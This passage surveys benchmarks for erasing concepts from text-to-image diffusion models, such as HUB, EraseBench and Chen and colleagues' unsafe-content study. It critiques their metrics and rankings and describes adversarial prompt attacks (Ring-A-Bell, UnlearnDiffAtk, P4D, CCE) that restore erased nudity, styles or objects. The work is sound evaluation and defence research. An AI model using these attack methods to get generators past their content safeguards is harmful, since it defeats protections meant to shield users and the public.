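The results can contradict one another. When the target is "dog", puppies and beagles should disappear under EraseBench, but Wang and colleagues count them as neighbours that should survive. The same conflict arises over kittens when the target is "cat", and over grizzlies and polar bears when it is "bear". A method that removes every dog therefore passes one test and fails the other. SEE, like EraseBench, requires that removing a category also removes its subtypes.

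This makes the link between κ and damage less clear. The table shows how many of the neighbours in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* are examples of the target.

| Target | κ | Neighbours that are the target | STEREO's neighbour preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 0 of 6 | 32.0 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 1 of 5 (kitten) | 27.6 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 4 of 7 (mare, stallion, foal, pony) | 14.7 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 4 of 5 (grizzly, polar bear, panda, cub) | 13.8 |
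| Dog | 0.89 | 5 of 5 (puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever) | 1.8 |

The order is the same in every column. A keep is part of a castle, but counting it would not change the order. STEREO's worst result, 1.8 for "dog", means it stopped the model drawing puppies, labradors and huskies, as someone who asked to remove dogs would want. For "horse", mares alone account for 0.78 of the 0.81. The estimate for "sunglasses", 0.99, is high for the same reason, since its neighbours include "shades". Horses do overlap with donkeys, zebras and mules, and donkeys alone cover 0.41 of the horse region, but the experiment cannot separate harm to these animals from successful removal of horses.

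EraseBench also contains mistakes. It requires a model to keep generating pandas after "bear" is removed, although pandas are bears, and it lists a violin as similar to an emerald, which must be a copying error. Its list of sensitive concepts raises a harder problem. When the target is nudity, the related concept that should survive is the Venus de Milo, and when the target is "gun", it is "weapon". A museum would want to keep the statue, but a children's app might not. A model can pass the "weapon" test by generating a sword, but also by generating the gun it was supposed to have forgotten.

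## The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark: six measures for each method

EraseBench and SEE concentrate on side effects. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (HUB; Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024, published at ICCV 2025) tests each method on six measures, three of which cover side effects at least in part. Faithfulness covers whether the target is removed and how good the images are. Alignment is how well images match their prompts, and pinpoint-ness is how well concepts close to the target survive. Multilingual robustness and attack robustness test removal again with translated and adversarial prompts, respectively. Efficiency measures the computing resources a method uses. Moon and colleagues conclude that no method does well on all six.

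### Concepts and prompts

HUB has 33 target concepts: ten celebrities (including Taylor Swift and Elon Musk), ten painters (including Monet and Warhol), ten copyrighted characters (including Pikachu and Mickey Mouse), and three kinds of unsafe content (nudity, violence and disturbing images). Moon and colleagues left out everyday objects because they think removing something as general as a car is rarely realistic. Each method produces 31 models, one for each celebrity, painter and character, and one that unlearns all three kinds of unsafe content.

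Every concept has 16,000 prompts: 10,000 in English, 1,000 in each of five other languages, and 1,000 adversarial ones. To write the English prompts, Moon and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, Meta's open language model, for 15 attributes of the target, such as setting, clothing or posture. They then asked it for prompts on every combination of one to three attributes. There are 575 combinations, so each one yields about 17 prompts. For unsafe content, they used a version of Llama altered to no longer refuse such requests.

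The effect of the new prompts is clearest for unsafe content, where Moon and colleagues also ran I2P. The table gives the percentage of images that Q16 flagged.

| Model | I2P prompts | HUB prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.9 | 64.7 |
| SLD | 16.0 | 33.9 |
| Receler | 17.3 | 27.2 |
| ESD | 18.9 | 34.3 |
| AC | 25.4 | 43.8 |
| SA | 25.7 | 32.7 |
| MACE | 27.4 | 34.4 |
| UCE | 35.6 | 60.3 |

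The base model produces unsafe images nearly twice as often on HUB's prompts as on I2P's, which leaves more room to tell methods apart. The ranking also changes, even though the judge and models are the same. SLD falls from first on I2P to third on HUB, while SA rises from fifth to second, so a developer choosing between them would pick SLD based on I2P and SA based on HUB. MACE removes about a fifth of the unsafe images on I2P and nearly half on HUB.

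For the other categories, the number of prompts matters less than the number of concepts. After ESD is applied, celebrities are still recognisable in 3.7% (Lady Gaga) to 21.2% (Leonardo DiCaprio) of images. With 10,000 images per person, the sampling error on the ten-person average is about 0.1 percentage points, but the spread between people implies that choosing a different ten could move the average by nearly two points. Testing ten times as many celebrities with a tenth of the prompts each would have given a more precise average with the same amount of computing.

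The prompts are also less varied than their number suggests. The sample prompts for celebrities, painters and characters place the target in different scenes but always name it, as in "Pikachu dressed in a medieval knight's armor, holding a sword". A method that blocks only the name can therefore score very well. Moon and colleagues argue that a large set is necessary because people can describe a concept in many ways, including with synonyms, but only the unsafe prompts regularly describe their target without naming it.

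### The judges

HUB uses Q16 to detect unsafe content, the GIPHY detector for celebrities, and InternVL2.5-8B, an open vision-language model, for painters and characters. InternVL2.5-8B receives three reference images that the base model made from a prompt, then the unlearned model's image for the same prompt. It has to check that at least one reference image shows the target, compare features one by one, and then output "yes", "no", "idk" or, if no reference image shows the target, "wrong".

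Moon and colleagues checked this judge on two outside collections. On pictures of five Disney characters, it recognised the correct character 83.2% of the time and gave false alarms 1.5% of the time. On computer-generated art in five movements, such as surrealism and ukiyo-e, the figures were 82.5% and 4.7%. Mickey Mouse is the only one of these ten concepts that is also a HUB target. Telling Monet from Renoir is probably harder than telling impressionism from ukiyo-e.

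These error rates make the best scores uncertain. The judge finds painters' styles in 3.8% of Receler's images, which is below its false alarm rate for art, so HUB can't show whether the true figure is 3% or zero. The judge also misses about one true case in six, so methods that leave a lot of the style behind look somewhat better than they are.

Some failures in the style category may also reflect the sitter's appearance rather than the artist's style. In one printed example, the prompt asks for Édouard Manet sitting at an outdoor café, which is a request for a portrait of the man. The judge's answer was "yes", and its reasons included the sitter's beard, hat and pose along with the brushwork.

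### Scores for seven methods

Moon and colleagues applied seven methods to Stable Diffusion v1.5, running SLD at its medium strength. SA (Selective Amnesia) trains the model to replace the target with a substitute while penalising changes to the weights that matter most for everything else. UnlearnCanvas left SA out because of the computation it needs. The table shows averages over the four categories, with shares in percent. The "rest of prompt" column has no figures for unsafe content.

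| Method | Target present | FID | Aesthetic score | Image-Reward | Rest of prompt | Close words | Other languages | Attack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.9 | 13.2 | 5.34 | 0.17 | 56.4 | 59.2 | 48.9 | 49.1 | 0 |
| SLD | 22.8 | 16.6 | 5.30 | 0.08 | 56.9 | 50.2 | 8.6 | 19.6 | 0 |
| AC | 30.1 | 14.2 | 5.31 | 0.13 | 60.1 | 52.8 | 19.8 | 28.0 | 37 |
| ESD | 14.3 | 14.5 | 5.27 | −0.08 | 54.8 | 26.0 | 6.9 | 14.8 | 106 |
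| UCE | 25.0 | 13.8 | 5.34 | 0.19 | 57.7 | 53.5 | 11.6 | 25.2 | 0.1 |
| SA | 17.3 | 32.6 | 5.10 | −0.32 | 50.8 | 13.1 | 8.0 | 16.6 | 29,980 |
| Receler | 8.6 | 15.2 | 5.27 | 0.01 | 49.7 | 31.6 | 2.8 | 10.7 | 100 |
| MACE | 14.8 | 15.3 | 5.26 | −0.35 | 56.6 | 30.6 | 12.2 | 12.5 | 140 |

Lower is better for the target, FID, other languages, attack and minutes, and higher is better for the rest.

### Faithfulness

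Faithfulness has three parts. The first is the target proportion,

target proportion = images in which the judge finds the target ÷ images generated

over the 10,000 English prompts. It is meant to catch a method that works on a handful of simple prompts and fails on realistic ones. The results depend heavily on the category (percent, lower is better):

| Method | Celebrities | Painters | Characters | Unsafe content |
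|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 62.8 | 63.8 | 68.3 | 64.7 |
| SLD | 1.2 | 21.3 | 34.9 | 33.9 |
| AC | 2.2 | 41.3 | 33.0 | 43.8 |
| ESD | 8.5 | 9.8 | 4.7 | 34.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 36.3 | 3.4 | 60.3 |
| SA | 0.2 | 19.9 | 16.3 | 32.7 |
| Receler | 0.8 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 27.2 |
| MACE | 0.2 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 34.4 |

ESD is the worst of the seven methods at suppressing celebrities, although Moon and colleagues write that ESD and Receler suppress targets best in every category. Their claim is nearly right for Receler. UCE's results vary most by category. It removes celebrities almost completely, leaves a painter's style in more than a third of images, and barely reduces unsafe content.

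The second part, general image quality, is the FID between real COCO photographs and images that the unlearned model makes from 30,000 COCO captions. A variant, FID-SD, compares the unlearned model's images with the base model's. FID-SD is more useful because a model's images can change without worsening its FID. After removing a celebrity, MACE has an FID of 12.98, slightly better than the base model's 13.20. But its FID-SD, averaged over all targets, is 4.56, against 3.20 for AC and 3.38 for UCE, so it changed the model's ordinary images more than those two methods did.

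The third part, target image quality, is the average score that a model of human aesthetic preferences gives to images generated from prompts for the target. It should reveal when a method produces ugly, garbled images for these prompts. However, the differences in score are small, and a high score does not always mean that the model is well preserved. On unsafe prompts, SLD's images score 5.32 and the base model's score 5.10, presumably because SLD's images show more pleasant subjects.

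### Alignment

The general alignment measure uses the same 30,000 COCO captions. ImageReward, a model trained on people's preferences between generated images, scores each image against its caption. PickScore, a second model of the same type, serves as a check. UCE scores 0.193, above the base model's 0.172, and ranks first in every category. MACE ranks last, almost entirely because of its unsafe-content model, which scores −1.403.

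Selective alignment covers what a user still wants when the prompt mentions a removed concept. For a prompt about Ariana Grande in a black jumpsuit before a city skyline with a hot air balloon, a language model lists everything except Ariana Grande and turns each item into a question. A vision-language model then answers the questions from the image:

selective alignment = "yes" answers ÷ questions asked

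HUB takes 1,000 prompts per concept for this test. It skips unsafe content, because there the unwanted concept colours the whole prompt.

Six-CD's in-prompt score also measures how well a method preserves the rest of the prompt, but HUB also reports the base model's score for comparison. Four of the seven methods draw the rest of the prompt at least as well as the base model does. Moon and colleagues suggest that the target competes with the other items, so removing it makes room for them. Pikachu is the clearest example. The base model includes 37.1% of the other items in its Pikachu scenes, and the figure rises to 73.4% after MACE removes Pikachu. ESD, SA and Receler do worse than the base model, with Receler lowest at 49.7% against the base model's 56.4%.

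### Pinpoint-ness

For each target, Moon and colleagues take the 100 words in WordNet, a dictionary database, that are closest to it according to CLIP. They generate ten images per word with the prompt "a photo of [word]". The score is the share of the 1,000 images that show what the word names. The words aren't picked by hand, so the test can reveal damage that nobody thought to look for.

After Pikachu is removed, for example, the words include other characters as well as yellow or rabbit-like things. Out of ten images for "banana", the base model gets eight right, UCE six, MACE four, ESD and SA two each, and Receler one. MACE's bananas are also the wrong colour. After Mickey Mouse is removed, UCE, ESD, Receler and MACE never draw a recognisable Minnie Mouse, though UCE otherwise does the least damage on this measure. After unsafe content is removed, ESD fails on every image of a baby,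 a doll or a machine.

Each of these examples uses only ten images, so only the large gaps mean much. The averages are more reliable, at 53.5% for UCE and 13.1% for SA against 59.2% for the base model. CLIP's neighbours can be odd, though. For example, "photograph" counts as close to unsafe content. The celebrity and painter scores are also mistakenly swapped between the main comparison and the detailed results. UCE loses almost nothing in one category (69.6% against 69.8%) and almost a quarter in the other (37.1% against 48.2%), but a reader can't be sure which is which.

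### Multilingual robustness

Stable Diffusion's text encoder learned some words in other languages from web captions, but unlearning methods generally take the target's name in English. HUB therefore uses a language model to translate 1,000 of each concept's prompts into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese, then recomputes the target proportion. This should expose methods whose edits depend on English words.

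AC removes two celebrities much less reliably when the prompts are translated. Taylor Swift appears in 2.1% of its images from English prompts and 44.4% from translated ones, and Tom Cruise in 0.5% and 37.5%. A name stays the same in translation, so AC's removal of these two must have depended on the English words around the name. The other eight celebrities stay below 10% with translated prompts, and Moon and colleagues do not explain the difference.

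The second is MACE on unsafe content. Q16 flags 34.4% of MACE's images from English prompts and 35.4% from translated ones, while the base model's rate falls from 64.7% to 32.2%. MACE therefore cuts unsafe content by about half in English but removes none in the other languages. Its edit may miss the translated words. Q16 may also be flagging some images because they are badly damaged, since this model scored −1.403 on ImageReward. The scores can't separate the two explanations.

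Otherwise, removal remains effective on translated prompts. Relative to the base model's rate in the same language setting, Receler leaves 42% of the unsafe content in English and 26% in translation, and SLD leaves 52% and 25%. The raw rates make removal in translation look even better, because the base model follows translated prompts less well. It draws Mickey Mouse in 73% of images from Spanish prompts but only 34% from Italian ones, probably because Italians call him Topolino. Most of HUB's targets are proper names that hardly change between these five languages, which all use the Latin alphabet. Korean or Arabic prompts would be a harder test, if the base model could follow them.

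Some of the numbers are also wrong. For characters, the French, German and Italian results for SLD and MACE are identical to their results for painters. Using only the Spanish and Portuguese results gives 23% for SLD instead of 15%, and about 3.5% for MACE instead of 5.7%. The captions in the detailed results also mislabel higher values as more robust, when lower values are.

### Attack robustness

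HUB's attack test uses Ring-A-Bell, which searches for a string of text that CLIP's text encoder places close to the target concept. The score is again the target proportion, measured over 1,000 such prompts. Receler has the lowest average, at 10.7%. On unsafe content, MACE is lowest at 36.0%, and UCE's 78.0% is almost the same as the base model's 79.6%.

Low rates for some other targets are little evidence of unlearning, because the attack hardly works even on the base model. Its prompts produce Taylor Swift in only 6.1% of that model's images and Buzz Lightyear in 4.2%. Six-CD filters such weak prompts out of its unsafe sets. Moon and colleagues describe the measure as a parameter-level check that covers paraphrased, indirect and obfuscated requests, but it is a narrower test than that, because it uses the same prompts for every unlearned model and builds them with the text encoder alone.

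### Efficiency, and the cost of HUB itself

Efficiency covers training time, GPU memory and storage. Training time is measured on a single A6000 GPU and includes data preparation. UCE takes a few seconds per concept and SA about 476 hours, or nearly three weeks. The other trained methods take between 15 minutes and two and a half hours.

SLD ranks first because it needs no training, but it takes longer to generate each image. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) timed it at 3.7 seconds per image, against 2.7 seconds for a model fine-tuned with AdvUnlearn. For a service that generates millions of images, that extra 38% would soon add up to more time than the few seconds UCE needs for training.

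For most methods, evaluation takes far longer than training. With one image per prompt, each concept needs 16,000 images for its prompts and 1,000 for pinpoint-ness, and each of the 31 models needs another 30,000 for COCO. The total is about 1.5 million images per method, or about 1,100 GPU-hours at 2.7 seconds per image, not including the time to judge them. HUB has results only for Stable Diffusion v1.5, and repeating the work on a second base model would double the time.

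### Ranking the seven

Moon and colleagues rank the methods from 1 to 7 on each of nine columns of results and average the ranks. UCE has the best average rank, 2.8, followed by Receler (3.3), AC and SLD (3.7 each), ESD (4.0), MACE (4.9) and SA (5.7).

The results support Moon and colleagues' main claim that no method excels throughout, since every method that leads on some measure has a serious weakness on another. Receler is best on the target proportion, in other languages and under attack, but last at drawing the rest of the prompt. AC is best at drawing the rest of the prompt but last on the three measures Receler leads. UCE is best on FID, aesthetic score, general alignment and pinpoint-ness, but sixth of seven on both the target proportion and attacks. SLD leads only on training time, and its FID is the second worst.

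The average rank is a poor guide to which method to use. Three of the nine columns measure removal and five measure retention or quality, so a method that changes little has an advantage. If unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.5 were ranked as an eighth method, it would come second with an average rank of 3.9, behind UCE (3.2) and just ahead of Receler (4.0). If the three removal columns together had the same weight as the five retention and quality columns, and time were excluded, Receler would lead with 2.8, followed by UCE with 3.4.

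The averaging method can change a method's rank even on a single measure. MACE is fifth on FID in the ranking, which weights each category equally, so the one unsafe-content model counts as much as ten celebrity models. Averaged over all 31 models, MACE's FID is 13.31, the best of the seven methods. Two characters, SpongeBob and Stitch, raise Receler's average FID for characters from 13.9 to 16.3. Their FIDs are 26.3 and 25.5, while those of the other eight characters lie between 13.3 and 14.5. Receler's scores for these two on all four COCO measures are almost identical to SA's, most likely because somebody scored SA's images by mistake.

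### Chen and colleagues: unsafe content only

Chen and colleagues cover unsafe content, one of HUB's four categories, in more depth. They divide it into nudity, violence and horror, and leave out hate and extremism because such images seldom have a distinctive look. They count 13 methods tested on Stable Diffusion v1.4, including three strength settings of SLD and two variants of ESD. They describe HUB as a benchmark for removing objects and styles that does not check unrelated concepts, but the published HUB has no objects, includes unsafe content and checks unrelated concepts in several ways.

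Their prompts come mostly from people rather than a language model. The sources are I2P, 500 posts from the forum 4chan, 404 prompts from Lexica and 30 prompts built from a template. Stable Diffusion made 8,015 images from them, and three experts labelled each image, judging 42.3% unsafe. The 4chan prompts were all highly toxic in wording but produced the lowest share of unsafe images, 23.1%, because many state opinions and describe nothing a model could draw.

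Chen and colleagues used these labels to choose a judge by how well it agreed with people on the benchmark's own images, a check that HUB lacks. They picked a visual question-answering model, which is asked whether an image shows things from a list, such as "blood" or "corpse". The image counts as unsafe if the probability of "yes" exceeds 0.5. For horror, the model found 94.8% of the images that the experts had marked, compared with 48.2% for a CLIP classifier and 16.0% for a classifier trained to detect unsafe images.

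Their main score, the erasure proportion (EP), is the share of unsafe images that a method removes. Six-CD also calculates it. Unlike HUB's target proportion, EP accounts for how often the base model fails. For nudity they add a second score, the EP for genitals, breasts and buttocks minus the EP for parts such as feet and bellies. This score falls when a method removes bodies in general, and SalUn did worst on it, at −6.4 points. The attack column below uses Ring-A-Bell prompts, and FID uses 10,000 COCO captions.

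| Method | EP, ordinary prompts (%) | EP, attack prompts (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD, medium | 58.4 | 32.0 | 24.0 |
| SLD, maximum | 91.8 | 96.1 | 33.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 70.6 | 94.0 | 22.2 |
| SalUn | 64.0 | 55.9 | 24.7 |
| MACE | 33.5 | 85.0 | 51.2 |
| AC | 29.0 | 22.2 | 19.3 |
| UCE | 26.1 | 45.6 | 33.7 |
| SPM | 5.5 | 5.8 | 19.4 |
| ESD-u | 5.4 | 24.4 | 17.8 |

The two EP columns come from different models. For ordinary prompts, each method had to remove all three themes at once, usually from a list of 14 keywords, while for attacks it removed one theme at a time. This probably explains why MACE and ESD-u seem to do better under attack. ESD-u's 5.4% is largely due to the long keyword list. Given only the nudity keywords, it removed 64% to 72% of the nude images on I2P.

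Chen and colleagues write that AdvUnlearn is the most robust method, but SLD at maximum strength scores higher. They have a good reason to discount SLD, since anyone with the code can switch it off. SLD scores differently at medium and maximum strength, and HUB tested only medium, so SLD's fifth place for removal there applies only to that setting.

The amount of training data matters just as much for some methods. SalUn removed 25% of the nude images generated from I2P prompts after training on 20 images, 81% after 200 and 97% after 1,000. Results for AC and MACE hardly changed. Filtering the original training data was less effective than any of these methods. Stable Diffusion v2.1, which Stability AI trained on filtered images, produced only 2.2% fewer unsafe images than v1.4 on the same prompts.

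Chen and colleagues sort the methods into three levels on six capabilities, rather than averaging the results into one ranking, and then recommend methods for four situations. Some of the advice has the same weakness as HUB's average rank. They suggest ESD-u and SPM for users who put image quality first, but these methods produce good pictures because they removed only about one unsafe image in twenty in the main test. They suggest AdvUnlearn and MACE for high-risk settings. AdvUnlearn is a sensible choice, but MACE has the worst FID in the table and an ImageReward of −1.88 on ordinary captions, so a service that adopted this version would become safer mainly by making its ordinary pictures worse.

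## Benchmarks built on attacks

Four automated attacks on image generators, published in autumn 2023, have become standard tests of unlearning: Ring-A-Bell, UnlearnDiffAtk, Prompting4Debugging (P4D) and MMA-Diffusion. HUB takes its adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell. UnlearnCanvas used UnlearnDiffAtk, which pushed every method's UA below 60%. The eval-unlearn library of Mansi and colleagues includes Ring-A-Bell, P4D and MMA-Diffusion.

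### Average case and worst case

A test on a fixed list of ordinary prompts estimates the average of s(p), the probability that the unlearned model draws the target concept for prompt p. This average measures how often users will run into the concept by accident. Someone who wants the concept will keep rewording until a prompt works, and can then reuse that prompt or post it online. For that person, the relevant number is the highest s(p) among all the prompts they could write. A model that fails on one prompt in 10,000 has an almost perfect average but still draws the concept for everyone who knows that prompt.

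Nobody can try every prompt, so an attack-based test starts from each prompt on a list and searches for an altered version that works:

share that work unaltered ≤ share for which the search finds a working version ≤ share for which a working version exists

The first inequality holds if the test also counts the unaltered prompts. The test reports the middle number, which is a lower bound on the last one. The gap between them depends on how good the search is.

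### What each test fixes

The four tests differ most in their threat model, which is what the attacker knows and can change. *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) introduces UnlearnDiffAtk for white-box attackers, who have the unlearned model's weights. The attacker also needs a picture of the unwanted content, but not the original model. P4D, from *Prompting4Debugging* (Chin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), requires the weights of both the unlearned and the original model.

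Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, need only a text encoder such as CLIP's, so they can write the prompts in advance and send the same ones to any model, including a black-box service whose weights they never see. *MMA-Diffusion* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) considers both white-box attacks on open models and black-box attacks on online services.

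| Test | Prompts | Judges | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk | From I2P: 142 for nudity, 756 for violence, 727 for illegal activity. Also 50 each for Van Gogh's style and four object classes | NudeNet, Q16, a classifier of 129 painting styles, an ImageNet object classifier | The judge finds the target in the image |
| P4D | From I2P: 854 for nudity, and all 4,703 together. Also cars and French horns. Filtered separately for each model | NudeNet, Q16, a car detector, an object classifier | The judge finds the target in at least one of three images |
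| Ring-A-Bell | From I2P: 95 for nudity, 250 for violence | NudeNet, Q16 | The judge finds the target in the single image |
| MMA-Diffusion | Descriptions of unsafe images that the attacker wants | NudeNet and LlavaGuard in *TEA* | The image is unsafe and matches the description |

P4D's filter keeps only prompts that produce unsafe images from the original model and safe ones from the unlearned model, so the unlearned model's failure rate is zero before the search begins. But each method gets its own list, with 361 nudity prompts for ESD and 204 for SLD at its strongest setting, so results for different methods aren't directly comparable.

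Measured success rates also depend on how many images each prompt is allowed. A prompt that produces nudity 20% of the time has a 20% success rate if it is judged on one image, but a 49% success rate if it is given three and any one of them counts. Success rates from P4D and Ring-A-Bell would differ for this reason alone.

MMA-Diffusion is the least suited to testing unlearning. Yang and colleagues designed it mainly to attack prompt filters and the safety checkers that inspect finished images. Their headline results are success rates of 83.33% on Midjourney and 90% on Leonardo.Ai, both online services. Unlearning researchers often reuse its prompts as a ready-made list, as in Six-CD. The original definition of success required an image to be unsafe and, more strictly, to match the description, but NudeNet and LlavaGuard check only whether it is unsafe.

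### Calculating an attack success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test prompts for which the unlearned model produces the target. Zhang, Jia and colleagues divide it in two:

ASR = pre-ASR + post-ASR

The pre-ASR is the share of prompts that produce the erased concept without an attack, and the post-ASR is the share that produce it only under attack. After ESD removed "church", for example, 7 of the 50 church prompts still produced a church, a pre-ASR of 14%. UnlearnDiffAtk raised this to 30 prompts, an ASR of 60%. The 23 added prompts give a post-ASR of 46%, and they make up 53% of the 43 prompts on which unlearning had seemed to work.

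The table repeats this calculation for other methods. All figures are percentages.

| Target | Method | Pre-ASR | Post-ASR | ASR | Initially blocked prompts that the attack broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | ESD | 2 | 30 | 32 | 31 |
| Van Gogh | FMN | 10 | 46 | 56 | 51 |
| Van Gogh | UCE | 62 | 32 | 94 | 84 |
| Church | ESD | 14 | 46 | 60 | 53 |
| Church | FMN | 52 | 44 | 96 | 92 |

The attack adds about 30 points for both ESD and UCE on Van Gogh, but it succeeds on 15 of the 49 prompts ESD had blocked and 16 of the only 19 UCE had blocked. An attack can add little when a method has removed little, so the post-ASR is misleading on its own.

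Zhang, Jia and colleagues write that a higher pre-ASR indicates that a model is inherently robust, but it indicates the opposite. They also report confirming beforehand that the unlearned models don't respond to the original prompts, yet UCE responded to 62% of the Van Gogh prompts. The table leaves out CA because its reported ASR of 77% isn't possible with 50 prompts.

Later papers use "ASR" more loosely. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) reports an "ASR" on I2P alongside those for MMA-Diffusion and UnlearnDiffAtk. The I2P figure is a pre-ASR, because plain I2P prompts involve no attack on the model.

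### How the methods compared

On nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk had an attack success rate (ASR) of 76.05% against ESD, 82.39% against SLD at its strongest setting and 97.89% against FMN. On violence, SLD instead had the lowest rate (62.57%), and ESD and FMN were both above 80%. For the four objects, the rates were 24% to 60% for ESD and 96% to 100% for FMN. P4D's rates on the same I2P prompts were within two points of UnlearnDiffAtk's, except on nudity, where UnlearnDiffAtk's rates were five or six points higher against SLD and ESD.

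Ring-A-Bell's results need to be compared with the base model's. The table gives the percentage of the 95 nudity prompts that succeeded. In the last column, a prompt counts as successful if any of three versions of the attack worked.

| Model | Original prompts | Ring-A-Bell | Any of three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.6 | 93.7 | 97.9 |
| ESD | 12.6 | 35.8 | 55.8 |
| SLD, strongest | 2.1 | 42.1 | 57.9 |
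| Negative prompt | 4.2 | 34.7 | 49.5 |
| FMN | 37.9 | 68.4 | 94.7 |
| CA | 58.9 | 89.5 | 96.8 |

The attack also raises the base model's rate, from 53% to 94%, so part of every increase comes from stronger requests for nudity. FMN's rate is 72% of the base model's on the original prompts and 73% under attack. The attack therefore exposed no new weakness in FMN, which had removed little to begin with, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge. SLD's rate rises from 4% of the base model's to 45%, so its protection does fail under attack. SLD also loses first place to the negative prompt and ESD, whose results differ by a single prompt.

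Repeated runs of UnlearnDiffAtk have given similar results for the older methods. The laboratory that created the attack later measured a 73.24% success rate against ESD on nudity, and *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* got 76.35%. Newer methods resist the attack much better. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* reports 19.14% for Receler and 2.81% for the more recent ACE. *Concept Acupuncturist* finds notably lower rates for its own method and for ConceptPrune and SAeUron than for ESD and UCE.

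The ranking of methods can change with the attack. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* reports an ASR of 53.13% under Ring-A-Bell for EAP, from *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, somewhat worse than ESD's 45.68%. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, EAP's rate was only 21.74%, against 76.35% for ESD. UnlearnDiffAtk was therefore the weaker test of EAP, even though it has more access to the model. A white-box attacker can also use Ring-A-Bell's prompts, so 53.13% is the better estimate of EAP's exposure.

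### What high and low rates mean

A high attack success rate (ASR) shows that the model can still produce the concept, if the detector is right. Because NudeNet often flags clothed people, a high rate based on NudeNet alone needs a visual check of the flagged images.

Some attacks would have succeeded without a directed search. Chin and colleagues tested this by inserting random words into the prompts or shuffling the prompts' word order. Against ESD, inserting random words succeeded on 14.13% of the nudity prompts, compared with 50.65% for the better of P4D's two versions. Against SLD at its strongest setting, shuffling succeeded on 27.74%, more than the 25.67% for one version of P4D. Baselines like these are a better guide to what the search contributed than the success rate of the original prompts.

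A low ASR shows only that this search failed within its budget. When Hsu and colleagues replaced their search algorithm with another, the ASR on nudity fell from 35.79% to 11.58% for ESD and rose from 34.74% to 56.84% for the negative prompt. The gap between the two defences grew from about 1 point to 45, although neither defence had changed. The second search's ASR on ESD was even below the 12.63% for the unaltered prompts, so anyone who saw only that search would have concluded that the attack doesn't work on ESD.

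More searching also finds more failures. P4D's success rate against ESD on nudity was between 50.65% and 59.00% for three prompt lengths, and 77.91% when Chin and colleagues combined the three. Such searches take a lot of compute. UnlearnDiffAtk takes about 26 minutes per prompt on one GPU, so running its 1,625 I2P prompts takes roughly 700 GPU-hours for each unlearned model. Ring-A-Bell's prompts only have to be generated once, so they require much less compute for a suite like HUB that tests dozens of models per method.

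Some defences obstruct an attack's search for prompts, as SLD's steering does with P4D. Chin and colleagues turned the protection off during the search and on again for the test, which raised the success rate of one version of P4D from 25.67% to 40.98% against SLD at its strongest setting. They call the obstruction "information obfuscation" and compare it to a known problem with image classifiers, where some defences looked strong only because they disrupted the attacker's calculations.

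Of the prompts that had worked against ESD, 94.90% also worked against SLD at its strongest setting. Only 17.78% of the prompts that had worked against SLD at that setting also worked against ESD. An evaluator who uses only prompts found by searching against the model under test can therefore miss a serious weakness.

A low ASR can also come from a damaged model. After removing "church", SHS and AdvUnlearn both had an ASR of 6% under UnlearnDiffAtk, but SHS had an FID of 68.02 and AdvUnlearn 18.06. *Concept Acupuncturist* notes that its method for removing nudity sometimes removes the whole person from the image on benchmark prompts. The ASR counts this as a complete success.

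### AdvUnlearn and training against the test

Once a test becomes standard, developers can train against it. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvUnlearn, which alternates between generating adversarial prompts against the current model and updating the model to resist them. It also trains on 243 harmless prompts to preserve image quality. AdvUnlearn comes from the same laboratory as UnlearnDiffAtk, the main attack used to test it. UnlearnDiffAtk's attack success rate on nudity was 73.24% against ESD and 21.13% against AdvUnlearn. The corresponding rates were 36% and 2% for Van Gogh, and 60% and 6% for "church".

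Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue that the test is fair because UnlearnDiffAtk is an "unseen" attack. The attack in AdvUnlearn's training compares the unlearned model's predictions with the original model's, as P4D does, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk uses a target image. The difference is real but small, because both attacks add a short prefix to the prompt, and P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk had nearly the same success rates on most of the 2023 tests.

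The same paper includes a stronger test with three more attacks. PEZ and PH2P generate a new prompt to match an image. CCE (Circumventing Concept Erasure) learns a new text vector from several images of the concept and inserts it directly among the prompt's vectors, so the attacker isn't limited to existing words. The table gives AdvUnlearn's ASR in percent.

| Target | CCE | UnlearnDiffAtk | PH2P | PEZ |
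|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 39.44 | 21.13 | 5.63 | 3.52 |
| Van Gogh | 28 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Church | 36 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Parachute | 48 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Tench | 24 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Garbage truck | 44 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

AdvUnlearn holds up well against attacks that use words, but CCE, which uses vectors, brings back erased objects in 24% to 48% of cases. Zhang, Chen and colleagues call this unsurprising because vectors give the attacker more freedom than words do.

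The gap is wider in *BARRIER* (2026), which introduces a method that involves no adversarial training. It reports the following ASRs for nudity.

| Model | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 74.73 | 90.27 | 90.52 | 94.73 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.05 | 3.40 | 0.00 | 66.31 |
| STEREO | 1.05 | 4.21 | 2.10 | 4.21 |
| BARRIER | 3.15 | 37.89 | 16.84 | 13.68 |

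AdvUnlearn does better than BARRIER by 34 points under UnlearnDiffAtk but worse by 53 points under CCE. STEREO does well on all three attacks. Its CCE result is unsurprising because its training already targets text vectors of that kind. *BARRIER* says that low rates are expected from methods optimised directly against these attacks. STEREO's robustness also comes with heavy damage to related concepts.

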